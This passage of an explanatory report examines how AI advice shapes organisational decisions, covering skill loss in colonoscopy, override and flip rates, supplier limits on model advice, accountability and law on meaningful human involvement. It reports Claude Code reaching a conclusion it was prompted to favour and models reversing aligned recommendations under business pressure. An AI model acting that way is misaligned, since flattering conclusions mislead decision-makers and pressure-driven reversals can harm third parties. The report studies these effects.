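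However, Bertran and colleagues created some of this variety on purpose by using four language models and five sets of instructions. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher when they strongly encouraged the AI to look for support than when they described the hypothesis as implausible. A company that buys one model and gives everyone the same prompt should expect less variety.

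A shared prompt can produce nearly unanimous conclusions from varied analyses. When Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis, its estimates barely changed, but the number of runs in which it concluded that the hypothesis was supported rose from two in 20 to 18 in 20. For Codex, the number rose only from three to five. A manager who has every department use a template requesting "evidence in favour of the plan" might therefore receive the same answer from all of them and mistake it for independent agreement.

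Some of the variety between runs is also due to chance. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that two AI agents could reach different conclusions from the same task and data. This is a reason for an organisation not to rely on a single run, but chance variation is a poor substitute for branches with different experience. If two loan officers disagree because one has spent ten years lending to farmers, the bank can ask her what she has learned.

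### Skill loss in colonoscopy

An organisation also forgets when its staff lose the ability to do the work themselves. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. One measure of its quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

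*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it only on some days. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and after its introduction. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

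Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors came to rely on the AI and were less focused without it. If so, trials that compare AI-assisted with unassisted examinations may exaggerate the benefit of AI. In the months after the AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with it, which is higher than the 22.4% without it but lower than the 28.4% before its introduction.

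But the low rate with AI could also mean that something other than skill had changed. The doctors' workload rose from 795 examinations in the first period to 1,382 in the second, partly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Busier doctors may have spent less time looking, but the study has no data on how long they took. The patients had changed too. The fall remained after adjusting for age and sex, but the patients could have differed in other ways.

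The centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest falls, as we would expect if those rates had been high partly by luck. Zhou (2025) adds in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that it is unclear whether all the later patients without AI had been assigned to that group at random. Even if they had been, random assignment could not make the earlier months comparable with the later ones.

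In June 2026, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues published *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a Norwegian study that tested what happens when doctors stop using AI. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. It measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so the rates aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

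| Study and doctors | Without AI, before | With AI | Without AI, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in skill after removing the AI. The apparent improvement among inexperienced doctors almost disappeared after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. But the study does not rule out a loss. For experienced doctors, the 95% confidence interval includes a fall of about five points, almost as large as the one in Poland, and some inexperienced doctors performed very few examinations in the last phase.

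Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers tested them without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. If so, it would be more like a lapse of attention than a lost ability. It would be easier to reverse, but still bad for a patient examined on a day without AI.

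A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues is more encouraging. According to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, doctors' unaided detection did not decline over three years of using AI, and doctors who had been good at finding adenomas improved. But doctors could have improved over three years for other reasons, and the research team included developers of the system. The letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026) points out that in the same study, doctors working without AI found more of the large and cancerous growths, and suggests that AI may distract doctors with trivial ones. A hospital that counts only whether a doctor found any adenoma would not notice if its doctors were finding fewer of the large and cancerous growths.

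The evidence so far is enough to warn of skill loss but not to predict it. Only the Polish study found a decline in skill, and it did the least to rule out changes in workload and patients as the cause.

### When people learn from AI

People can also learn from AI. He et al. ran two randomised experiments with 576 medical novices at a Chinese hospital. In the first, 336 of them attended a short workshop on ten lung scans and then classified 30 new scans as benign or malignant. In the workshop, some saw an AI system's output, which outlined each suspicious spot, estimated the probability of cancer and listed relevant features. Only some participants had the AI's help with the new scans.

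Novices who never had AI were right 67.8% of the time. Those who had it only in the workshop scored 71.0% on their own, so they had learned something that lasted. Those who had it only for the new scans scored 75.5%, and those who had it both times scored 81.3%. The AI was right on 25 of the 30 scans, or 83.3%. In the second experiment, novices who had AI help with the first 15 scans did better on the remaining 15 without it.

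Better individuals don't necessarily make a better group, because a second opinion is less useful if everyone makes the same mistakes. He and colleagues therefore calculated how often a majority of three novices would be right. If each is right with probability $p$ and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p).$$

Simulated committees of novices trained with AI scored 73.3%, but would have scored almost 80% if their members' errors had been independent. They fell short because members tended to misread the same scans. Committees of novices who never had AI scored 70.5%, against 75.6% if their errors had been independent. Training with AI thus made the committees more accurate but slightly widened this shortfall, from 5.1 to 6.4 points. Giving novices AI help with the new scans narrowed it to about 2 points. Using the same AI therefore does not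 always make people's errors more alike, since a good system can correct mistakes that most of them would otherwise share.

Other studies suggest that people learn less when AI gives them a finished answer. In research cited by He and colleagues, students who had used an ordinary chatbot for mathematics did worse once they lost access to it, and programmers who had used AI to learn a new software library understood it less well. In another study, the losses were mainly among people who got complete solutions. Professional Go players, by contrast, made better moves in tournaments after studying those of a superior AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) also reports better results among doctors who had trained with AI, but the study included only six doctors.

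The lung-scan AI showed novices where to look and which features mattered, so they could connect its prediction to something visible. A loan officer who sees only the word "refuse" has much less to learn from. The hospital also knew the right answer for every scan, from surgery or three years of follow-up, whereas the bank never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. An officer who learns from the bank's software may therefore also learn its mistakes about those applicants.

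## Who controls a decision that a person only approves

A loan officer who learned her job from the bank's software will usually agree with its recommendations, and so will one who has stopped reading the files. Nobody can tell them apart by their signatures. In the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), the company executive Tony Bader argues that a signature identifies who was accountable for a decision but not who shaped it. A signature is evidence of formal authority. To establish that an approver also has real authority, we need to know whether she judged the case herself and whether a different judgment would have changed the outcome.

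### Why a low override rate proves little

The override rate is the easiest figure to collect, because the software already records it. Suppose an officer and the software judge the same yes-or-no cases without seeing each other's answers, and each is right 95% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

$$0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.9025 + 0.0025 = 90.5\%.$$

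An officer whom the software does not influence would therefore normally override it 9.5% of the time. The rate would be lower if the officer and the software tended to make mistakes on the same hard cases, and zero if they made exactly the same mistakes.

An officer who never opens a file could produce the same figure by rejecting 9.5% of the recommendations at random to look diligent. The bank can distinguish her from an officer who judges each case independently by checking who was right when the officer and the software disagreed. In yes-or-no cases, an independent officer who is as accurate as the software is wrong in half of her overrides, while an officer who overrides at random is wrong in 95% of them, because the software is right 95% of the time. But this check requires outcomes, and the bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

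A high override rate is a little more informative, since it shows that the officer sometimes rejects recommendations. She may still have little control over the decisions that matter most, for example if she overrides the software on small overdrafts but accepts its recommendation on every business loan.

### Better evidence of real authority

The flip rate separates influence from agreement. The independent officer agrees with the software 90.5% of the time, but her flip rate is zero because her choice doesn't depend on which option the software favours. For the analysts in the farming-cooperative trial, the flip rate was 72 points. Measuring it requires randomising the advice, which a bank could reasonably do only with practice cases or between equally acceptable options, because otherwise its software would sometimes recommend refusing good borrowers.

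Withholding advice is less risky than reversing it. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), clinicians reviewed four written cases and received AI advice on all but one, chosen at random, so the researchers could also observe unaided decisions. They also compared the quality of the clinicians' decisions with that of simulated decisions that always followed the AI, which is a good way to check whether the person adds anything. A bank could similarly hide the recommendation on one application in twenty.

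That comparison will understate the software's influence if the officer has already picked up patterns from its recommendations, because her unaided decisions will then resemble them. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) distinguishes trials that randomise individual cases from those that randomise decision-makers or groups of them. The bank could use the second design to keep some officers away from the software entirely. This would give a cleaner comparison, but the bank would need many more officers.

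The bank could also plant known errors, for example by inserting 20 applications with plainly wrong recommendations. If the officer normally caught at least 14% of such errors, she would have less than a 5% chance of missing all 20. The bank must include correct recommendations too, since an officer who rejected everything would catch every error.

An approver who catches seeded errors can stop a bad decision, but she may not control the choice between reasonable options. The analysts who used Claude Code made few severe errors, yet they usually chose what the agent favoured. The flip rate measures how far the AI determines which acceptable option an approver chooses.

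The time an officer spends on a file is useful mainly for showing that she did not read it. If a file takes ten minutes to read and she approves 60 in an hour, she has not read most of them. A longer time is weaker evidence that she did read a file, because she may have had it open while she was on the phone.

Access to the raw case also matters, because an approver can't correct a summary if it is all she sees. But the radiologists who estimated bone age had the original X-ray and still could not settle their disagreements with the AI. The approver needs evidence that bears on the disputed point, and the bank needs to know whether she looked at it.

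Asking a manager whether she feels in control of a decision doesn't establish that she is. Albabtain distinguishes perceived agency from enacted agency, because managers may feel included in a decision while having little practical discretion.

### Thresholds, prompts and data

When a person only approves a decision, someone else may control it. Suppose software scores 1,000 loan applicants and recommends refusing the 300 whose default risk is above 20%. Officers override nine of those refusals, or 3%. An analyst in the risk department then lowers the cut-off to 18%, so the software recommends refusing another 60 applicants, whom the officers would otherwise have approved. If the officers again override 3%, about 58 of these applicants are refused loans. By changing one setting, the analyst has altered more than six times as many outcomes as the officers did with their overrides.

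A language model's prompt can have the same effect. If a manager tells the model to mention employment gaps whenever it summarises a job application, the recruiter will read what looks like a warning about any parent who took two years off. The recruiter does not see the instruction that made the gap prominent.

The people who choose the data also influence the decision. Suppose an engineer leaves out income from self-employment because it is difficult to verify. Self-employed applicants then look poorer than they are, and a loan officer who sees only a score cannot tell. The engineer may have made this choice years before the officer joined the bank, without thinking of it as a lending decision.

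### How a supplier can limit the advice

A company that buys a language model also inherits its supplier's decisions. The company can write its own prompts, and its staff can ask their own questions, but the supplier has already trained the model towards values such as safety and honesty, a process developers call alignment. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, asks how far a company can then change the model's advice. The behavioural feasible set is the range of recommendations the model can realistically produce under the supplier's constraints.

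Park defines it mathematically. For a decision $x$, let $p_0$ describe how often the model recommends each option when the question is neutral, and let $p$ describe how often it does so after the company adds context. The feasible set is

$$\mathcal{F}(x) = \{\,p : D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, p_0) \le \kappa(x)\,\}.$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. $\kappa(x)$ limits how far the answer can move from the neutral answer. The supplier largely determines this limit, and a prompt can move the answer as far as the limit but cannot raise it.

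Suppose there are two options and the model normally favours one with probability $p_0$. To make it favour the other, the company needs a budget of at least

$$\kappa_{\text{rev}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\big[4p_0(1-p_0)\big].$$

This comes to 0.51 when the model chooses its usual option 90% of the time, 1.61 at 99% and 2.76 at 99.9%. It is therefore much harder to shift a model away from an option it almost always chooses than from one it usually chooses.

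Nobody outside the supplier can observe the budget, so Park tested whether recommendations changed. The experiment used 20 business dilemmas. In one, contamination at a food factory is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can either keep producing and monitor it or halt production to find the source. Park asked each model for a recommendation under neutral wording and then under pressure from shareholders, a financial crisis or competitors, and collected 50 answers for every version.

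| Model | Dilemmas where it favoured the option in line with alignment | Reversals under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, before alignment training | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 (66.7%) |
| Llama, after alignment training | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 (8.8%) |
| GPT | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 (25.0%) |
| Claude | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 (1.7%) |

A model reversed if it favoured the aligned option under neutral wording but recommended the alternative more than half the time under pressure. The choice of supplier made a large difference on some subjects. In dilemmas about harm to third parties, GPT reversed in 78% of the tests and Claude in 11%. Neither reversed in any dilemma about physical safety or honesty.

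In a second experiment, the two versions of Llama ranked five groups by priority in eight business decisions. Before alignment training, Llama put shareholders first in 69% of its answers and customers first in 8%. After training, the figures were 28% and 42%. The overall imbalance between the groups hardly changed, so the training replaced one set of priorities with another. A manager who asks such a model for neutral advice on cutting costs won't know which priorities the advice reflects.

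The comparison between the two Llama versions is the best evidence that training caused the difference, because they share an architecture. But the training also taught the model to follow instructions, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of its values. The unaligned version's high reversal rate is also less impressive than it looks, because in the cases where it favoured the aligned option, it chose that option only 58% of the time on average. A slight push or chance variation could take that below half.

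Park had no unaligned versions of GPT and Claude to compare, and could only infer a constraint from the models' answers. All the models were small, including gpt-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and the prompts were deliberately simple. More detailed instructions might have shifted their answers further, and larger models might respond more or less strongly.

A low reversal rate isn't necessarily a fault, either. Threatened bankruptcy doesn't make contaminated food safer, so a good adviser might recommend halting production in every version of the dilemma. Park's measure shows how often the advice changes, but not whether it should. The factory's manager can also keep production going whatever the model recommends. The supplier's limits on the model's advice limit her decisions only to the extent that she defers to that advice or doesn't think of the options it leaves out.

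Park suggests that companies may welcome these limits. If two departments disagree about safety and speed, a model that consistently favours safety can settle the argument and make a political choice look like a technical result. Over time, the company might hand over more of its contested decisions to the model and become worse at resolving them itself. This is speculation, but it fits the older idea of a routine as a truce between people whose interests conflict.

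### What gets lost before the signature

An approver can also lose control when nobody limits her choices and every contributor does a competent job. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (Hill, 2026) proposes a theory of how this happens. An analysis might conclude with moderate confidence that option A performs best if demand stays above a certain level and a particular supplier remains available. After several people and systems have summarised the analysis, the executive reads only that it identifies option A as optimal.

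Hill calls this loss of conditions, doubts and dissent "qualification attrition". It leaves what he calls a formation–authorisation gap between the grounds that matter for a decision and those that the person authorising it can find, understand and challenge. The gap depends on which information disappears, not how much, so a one-page summary that keeps the crucial condition can leave a smaller gap than a long report in which that condition is hard to find.

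In a simple illustration, an analysis with four important caveats passes through three summaries, each of which keeps any given caveat 90% of the time. The chance that all four reach the executive is $0.9^{12}$, or about 28%, even though no single summary leaves out much. AI could make the problem worse by adding more summaries that look complete, although Hill points out that organisations had this problem long before AI.

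Hill makes four predictions:

1. Greater attrition widens the gap, even when each contributor is competent.
2. A wider gap makes poorly supported decisions more likely, even if the analysis was good and people relied on it appropriately at each stage.
3. An independent challenge preserves more caveats than extra AI outputs based on the same premises, provided that the challenge reaches the approver.
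4. Narrowing the gap while keeping a real power to intervene improves accountability more than adding another nominal approval.

These predictions are untested. Hill's article reports no experiment, and he accepts that if the theory's new concepts explain nothing that existing ones don't, it is only a useful synthesis. Researchers could test the theory by giving executives the same analysis with and without its caveats. The theory does identify a weakness in the measures described earlier, because an executive may spend an hour on a paper and challenge every sentence in it without learning of a condition that someone removed two drafts earlier.

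Under the theory, a person can exercise authority without inspecting every output. An executive may, for example, approve in advance the rules, thresholds and permissions under which a system acts. She then needs to understand the grounds for that policy and its exceptions, but not the grounds for each transaction.

### Who should answer for an approved decision

Holding the last person in the chain responsible can create what Madeleine Clare Elish in 2019 called a "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure despite having had little control. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. A loan officer who has one minute per file is in this position if the bank presents her signature as proof of human oversight and then disciplines her when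 the software makes a mistake.

The reply is that approvers should answer for what they sign. Hill assumes that assigning a task to a system does not by itself discharge the obligations of a role. If software removed the approver's responsibility, she would have little reason to read the file, and a company could escape responsibility by buying more software. Unlike a crumple zone, an approver can also usually refuse to sign something she has had no chance to check.

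This reply is convincing when the officer had the time, the evidence and the power to refuse, but much weaker when she would lose her job for refusing or the error was in data she could not see. Punishing her in those cases would not improve her judgement, and fear of blame could make her defer more. The bank should answer for giving her one minute per file, but if she had a reasonable amount of time, she is responsible for how she used it.

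Kropp and Renner (2026), in *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*, argue that responsibility arises within the whole arrangement of people, organisations and technology, and can't be assigned to separate actors. Their example is a boy with compulsive handwashing whose therapists offer him a wristband that detects stress. The therapists depend on his parents, on technicians and on sensor processing that they barely understand or control.

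The example makes it plausible that no one person is responsible for the whole treatment. But if a bank wrongly refuses a loan, the applicant needs somebody to answer her complaint, and she can't get that from a network. Hill's approach is more practical here. Following the political scientist Mark Bovens, he asks who must account to whom, and for what conduct. The officer can answer for the file she read, the risk department for the cut-off and the supplier for a change to the model.

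Contracts can undermine this division. In the UK, the Joint Committee on Human Rights concludes in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, and that responsibility should rest with those best able to prevent harm. However, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data regulator, has warned that companies remain responsible for protecting personal data even when AI acts autonomously (Hodge, 2026, *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO*).

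### Where the law draws the line

Several laws give people extra protection when a machine makes or influences a decision about them. They differ in how much human involvement it takes to change the rules that apply. The position in December 2026 is:

| Law | When it applies | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | Significant decisions based solely on automated processing | In force |
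| EU AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring and credit | Postponed to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | In force since 5 February 2026 |
| Colorado Senate Bill 26-189 | Technology that materially influences consequential decisions | Due to start on 1 January 2027 |

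Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and explicit consent. A company might try to avoid the rule by having an employee sign each decision, or by arguing that it only supplied a score.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored a person whom a lender then refused a loan. SCHUFA argued that the lender made the decision, but in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise the applicant could be left without legal protection, because the agency would claim to have decided nothing and the lender would be unable to explain the score.

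The German court in the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse consumer loans almost every time. Agreement alone doesn't prove influence, as the example of the independent judges shows, but it is stronger evidence here because lenders obtained the score to help them decide, rather than to compare it with a decision they had already made. The same reasoning could apply to a ranking given to a recruiter, but a court would have to decide whether she drew strongly on it.

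Article 14 of the AI Act requires suppliers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output and stop the system. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July moved them to December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and credit assessment. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the delay covers the part of the Act that contains Article 14.

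Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, British law now treats a decision as solely automated when there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The person affected then has the right to receive information, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. The ICO, quoted by Inside Privacy, describes the change as one from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

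Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, points out that these safeguards do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even where AI materially influences the outcome. An employer therefore has a good deal to gain from showing that a person was meaningfully involved. For public authorities, Huq considers the Tameside duty, a principle from a 1976 court case that requires decision-makers to take reasonable steps to inform themselves. The duty could matter when an official signs a recommendation without making enquiries, but it would not normally help someone refused by a private bank, because it governs public bodies.

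The Act does not specify how many minutes or overrides make involvement meaningful, but ministers can make regulations that settle whether particular kinds of case meet the test. Writing about recruitment, Chambers and Partners advises that a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. An approver may have that ability and authority without using them. In a draft assessment, the ICO (2026) found evidence that organisations were implementing meaningful involvement inconsistently.

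A code of practice on AI and automated decisions should give more detail. According to Burges Salmon (2026), regulations in force since 12 May require the ICO to prepare the code, which the firm expected later in the year. Privacy Laws & Business' *UK Report November 2026* (2026) still carried an article on what to expect from it.

Whether the recruiter was involved depends on which decision is in question. If she reads ten shortlisted files and chooses one candidate, she is involved in that hire but not in the 190 rejections that produced the shortlist. According to Wiggin, the ICO's draft guidance proposes a broad meaning of "decision", so each of those rejections could count as an automated decision if its effect is significant enough. An employer could not then use the recruiter's signature on the offer to show that she was involved in the rejections.

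Colorado's approach makes it harder to avoid regulation by having a person sign off on a decision. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology whose output is more than a trivial factor in a consequential decision and affects the decision's outcome, including by ranking or narrowing the options. A tool that produces a shortlist can therefore fall under the law even though a person makes the final choice. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted in May that a lawsuit by xAI could delay the law's start date.

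The law also requires suppliers of the systems that approvers use to tell their customers about updates likely to affect a system's results, including changes to model parameters and default settings. This duty covers only products meant for such decisions, for example because the supplier marketed or licensed them for that purpose, so a company whose recruiters use an ordinary chatbot may not be told about updates. Holland & Knight (2026) reports that the law voids contract clauses that would compensate a party for its own discriminatory use of the technology.

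The law's definition of automated decision-making technology excludes software used solely to summarise or draft information for human review. This exemption spares companies a lot of paperwork, but it could also exempt a summary that omits the only fact in an applicant's favour.

After an adverse outcome, a person in Colorado will be able to request "meaningful human review", as far as is commercially reasonable. The law requires a reviewer who has relevant training and the authority to change the decision, considers the available primary evidence, understands the main factors behind the output and "does not default to the system output". The bank could prove training with a certificate and access to evidence with a computer log. But a reviewer who agrees with the software in 90.5% of cases may be defaulting to it or judging every case independently, so the state's attorney general, who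 enforces the law, would need better evidence than the override rate.

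## Ways to arrange the decision so that human judgement counts

A bank could pass every legal test of meaningful human review and still make worse loans than its software would alone, if its officers often override the software and are usually wrong when they do. We therefore need to know whether people and AI together decide better than either does alone.

### Whether people and AI do better together

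*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and people working with AI. The paper uses Hedges' g to compare results from tests with different scoring. Hedges' g is roughly the difference in average performance divided by the standard deviation. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points.

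People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23). The loss was in decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27). Creation tasks, such as writing, had an estimated gain (g = 0.19). Only 34 of the 370 comparisons involved creation, so that gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

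Whether people or the AI performed better alone mattered even more. When people were better, adding AI produced a gain of 0.46 over people alone, but when AI was better, adding people produced a loss of 0.54 compared with AI alone. One of the studies showed both effects using the same procedure across several tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. At identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust themselves.

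Most of those experiments used older, non-generative AI. In October 2026 the same team published an update in *AutoAnalysis* that covers only generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). They used AI agents to find and read the studies, and included 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure uses only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI alone. Its confidence interval overlaps with the 2024 one, so it doesn't show that the loss has grown.

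Some experiments do find a joint gain. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, outperformed GPT-4o alone, and they improved even on questions that the AI could not solve by itself. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people and GPT-4o could divide up fact-checking in a way that beat GPT-4o alone. But when they estimated the result for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, the best division of work was only negligibly better than leaving everything to the AI.

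*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) offers an explanation. If $\tau_A$ is the AI's capability, an assisted person can beat both the AI and an unassisted person only when

$$\tau_{\text{aug}} < \tau_A < \tau_{\text{auto}}.$$

Combining a person's judgement with AI advice works best when the AI's capability lies between two thresholds. Below the lower one, people misuse weak advice so much that it does more harm than good. Above the upper one, the organisation does better without the person. The range between them narrows as the person's information overlaps more with the AI's. As AI improves, a loan officer who has met the applicant can therefore stay useful for longer than one who works from the same file as the software.

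### Five arrangements

An organisation can change how the person and the AI share a decision without changing either of them. At the bank, five possible arrangements would work like this:

| Arrangement | Procedure | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Record the human view first | The officer enters her own estimate before she sees the software's | Her time on every file |
| Withhold some advice | The software makes a recommendation on some applications only | No help with the others |
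| Present a case for each option | The officer reads the best argument for approval and the best for refusal | A good argument for the wrong answer |
| Assign whole cases | The software decides some applications and officers decide the rest | Nobody checks the software's share |
| Audit without AI | Officers decide a random sample without any recommendation | More mistakes in the sample, if the advice is good |

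### Recording the human view first

If the officer records her decision before seeing the recommendation, the bank can see how far the recommendation moved her. It is less clear whether this improves her final decision. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 227 professional radiologists. In one version, the radiologists assessed each patient first without AI and then with it. The researchers found no evidence that the order affected diagnostic quality. They used this version to study how radiologists combine information, so it is only indirect evidence about a policy of recording decisions first.

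Once the bank has both the person's answer and the AI's, a computer could choose between them. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried this on questions about knowledge, long documents and deception. Using rules based on the person's and the AI's confidence raised accuracy to 69.3%, from 68.9% for the AI alone. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested 260 set-ups on tasks such as spotting unsafe plans. Even with the best rule for each set-up, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points lower than using only the person or only the AI, whichever was more accurate.

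Averaging the two estimates would give the officer a reason to misreport hers. Suppose the bank lends when the average estimate of default risk is below 20%. She thinks the risk is 15% and expects the software to estimate 29%, so the average would be 22% and the bank would refuse the loan. If she reports 5%, the average falls to 17% and the applicant gets the loan, but the bank has no record of what she actually thought the risk was.

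### Advising only where it helps

McLaughlin and Spiess's 2022 model, in which fear of blame makes people follow advice, gives one reason to withhold some recommendations. Their second model, in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (2024), doesn't depend on why people follow advice. They treat a recommendation much as medical researchers treat a drug. For each applicant, a hiring manager has three potential decisions: one if the system recommends rejection, one if it recommends nothing and one if it recommends hiring. We see only one of these decisions, just as we never see how a patient who took a drug would have done without it.

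Each potential decision is either to hire or to reject, so there are eight possible patterns:

| Response | System recommends rejection | No recommendation | System recommends hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Ignore | Hire | Hire | Hire |
| Comply | Reject | Reject | Hire |
| Comply | Reject | Hire | Hire |
| Defy | Hire | Reject | Reject |
| Defy | Hire | Hire | Reject |
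| Change | Hire | Reject | Hire |
| Change | Reject | Hire | Reject |

McLaughlin and Spiess assume that a recommendation never moves the manager's decision away from what it recommends, which rules out the last four rows. The remaining labels describe her response to a single applicant, so she may comply for one applicant and ignore the system for another. A recommendation affects the outcome only when she complies.

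Suppose a hiring system can't distinguish between 100 applicants, 60 of whom would be good employees. Its best recommendation is to hire them all, which is right 60 times. The manager has met the applicants and would be right 80 times without advice. If she follows the recommendation in a random half of the cases, she will be right only about 70 times, so it would be better for the system to make no recommendation.

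Now suppose she complies only when she is unsure. She is certain about 50 applicants and right about all of them. She would judge 30 of the other 50 correctly on her own, but 35 of them are good, so following the recommendation to hire them all makes her right 35 times. Her total rises from 80 to 85. Whether the same recommendation helps or harms her decisions therefore depends on when she complies.

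The company rarely knows when its managers will comply, so McLaughlin and Spiess derive a cautious rule. Take applicants who look the same to the system and whom managers would hire without advice, and let $m$ be the share who turn out badly. Rejecting a good applicant costs $c_I$ and hiring a bad one costs $c_{II}$. Assume that managers are at least $\kappa$ times as likely to comply when their own decision would be wrong as when it would be right. The system should recommend rejection if

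$$m \ge \frac{c_I}{c_I + \kappa\, c_{II}}.$$

When the two errors are equally serious and compliance is unrelated to mistakes ($\kappa = 1$), the threshold is 50%. It falls to 25% if managers are three times as likely to comply when they are wrong as when they are right, and rises to 67% if they are half as likely. A similar rule covers recommendations to hire, and if neither threshold is met, the system makes no recommendation. A company that doubts its managers' ability to recognise bad advice should therefore have the system make fewer recommendations.

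In the accompanying experiment, 1,083 people each made 25 hiring decisions about invented applicants. Participants knew which job each applicant wanted, while the system had only the applicant's personality type. Either fact alone was enough to decide correctly 76% of the time. All the applicants for engineering jobs were good, so participants needed no help deciding on them.

| System | How it chose its recommendations | Correct decisions |
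|---|---|---|
| None | No advice | 69.5% |
| Predictive | Its own best decision for all applicants | 76.2% |
| Triage | As predictive, but silent on two personality types | 78.8% |
| Complementary | Its best decision for applicants other than engineers | 81.6% |
| Complementary triage | As complementary, but silent on the same two types | 80.1% |

The most successful system never withheld advice. It did best because it aimed its advice at the applicants participants were unsure about, and participants mostly overrode its advice on engineers. Withholding some advice improved results by 2.6 points for the predictive system but did not help for the complementary one. This gain may not have come from making people think for themselves. Participants could see which personality types received which advice, so when they received none, they could infer that the applicant was one of two types.

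Participants also had a chart showing exactly how job and personality determined who was good. No real company has such a chart, and 376 of the 961 people who received advice still misunderstood something about their system. In a related proposal, Alex Moehring, who worked on the radiology and fact-checking studies, told MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy that developers could train AI to concentrate on information people aren't already using. He did not present this as a design he had tested.

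### Presenting a case for each option

A single recommendation gives the officer one side of the argument. If she reads the best case for approval and the best case for refusal, she might notice what the software's recommendation leaves out. Xu and colleagues tested something close to this on the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident. People saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, compared with 37.7% for the AI alone.

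The lead over the AI is too small to mean much with 122 test questions. People also gained mainly where the AI was already right (17.4 points). Where it was wrong, they gained 5.3 points, which could easily be due to chance.

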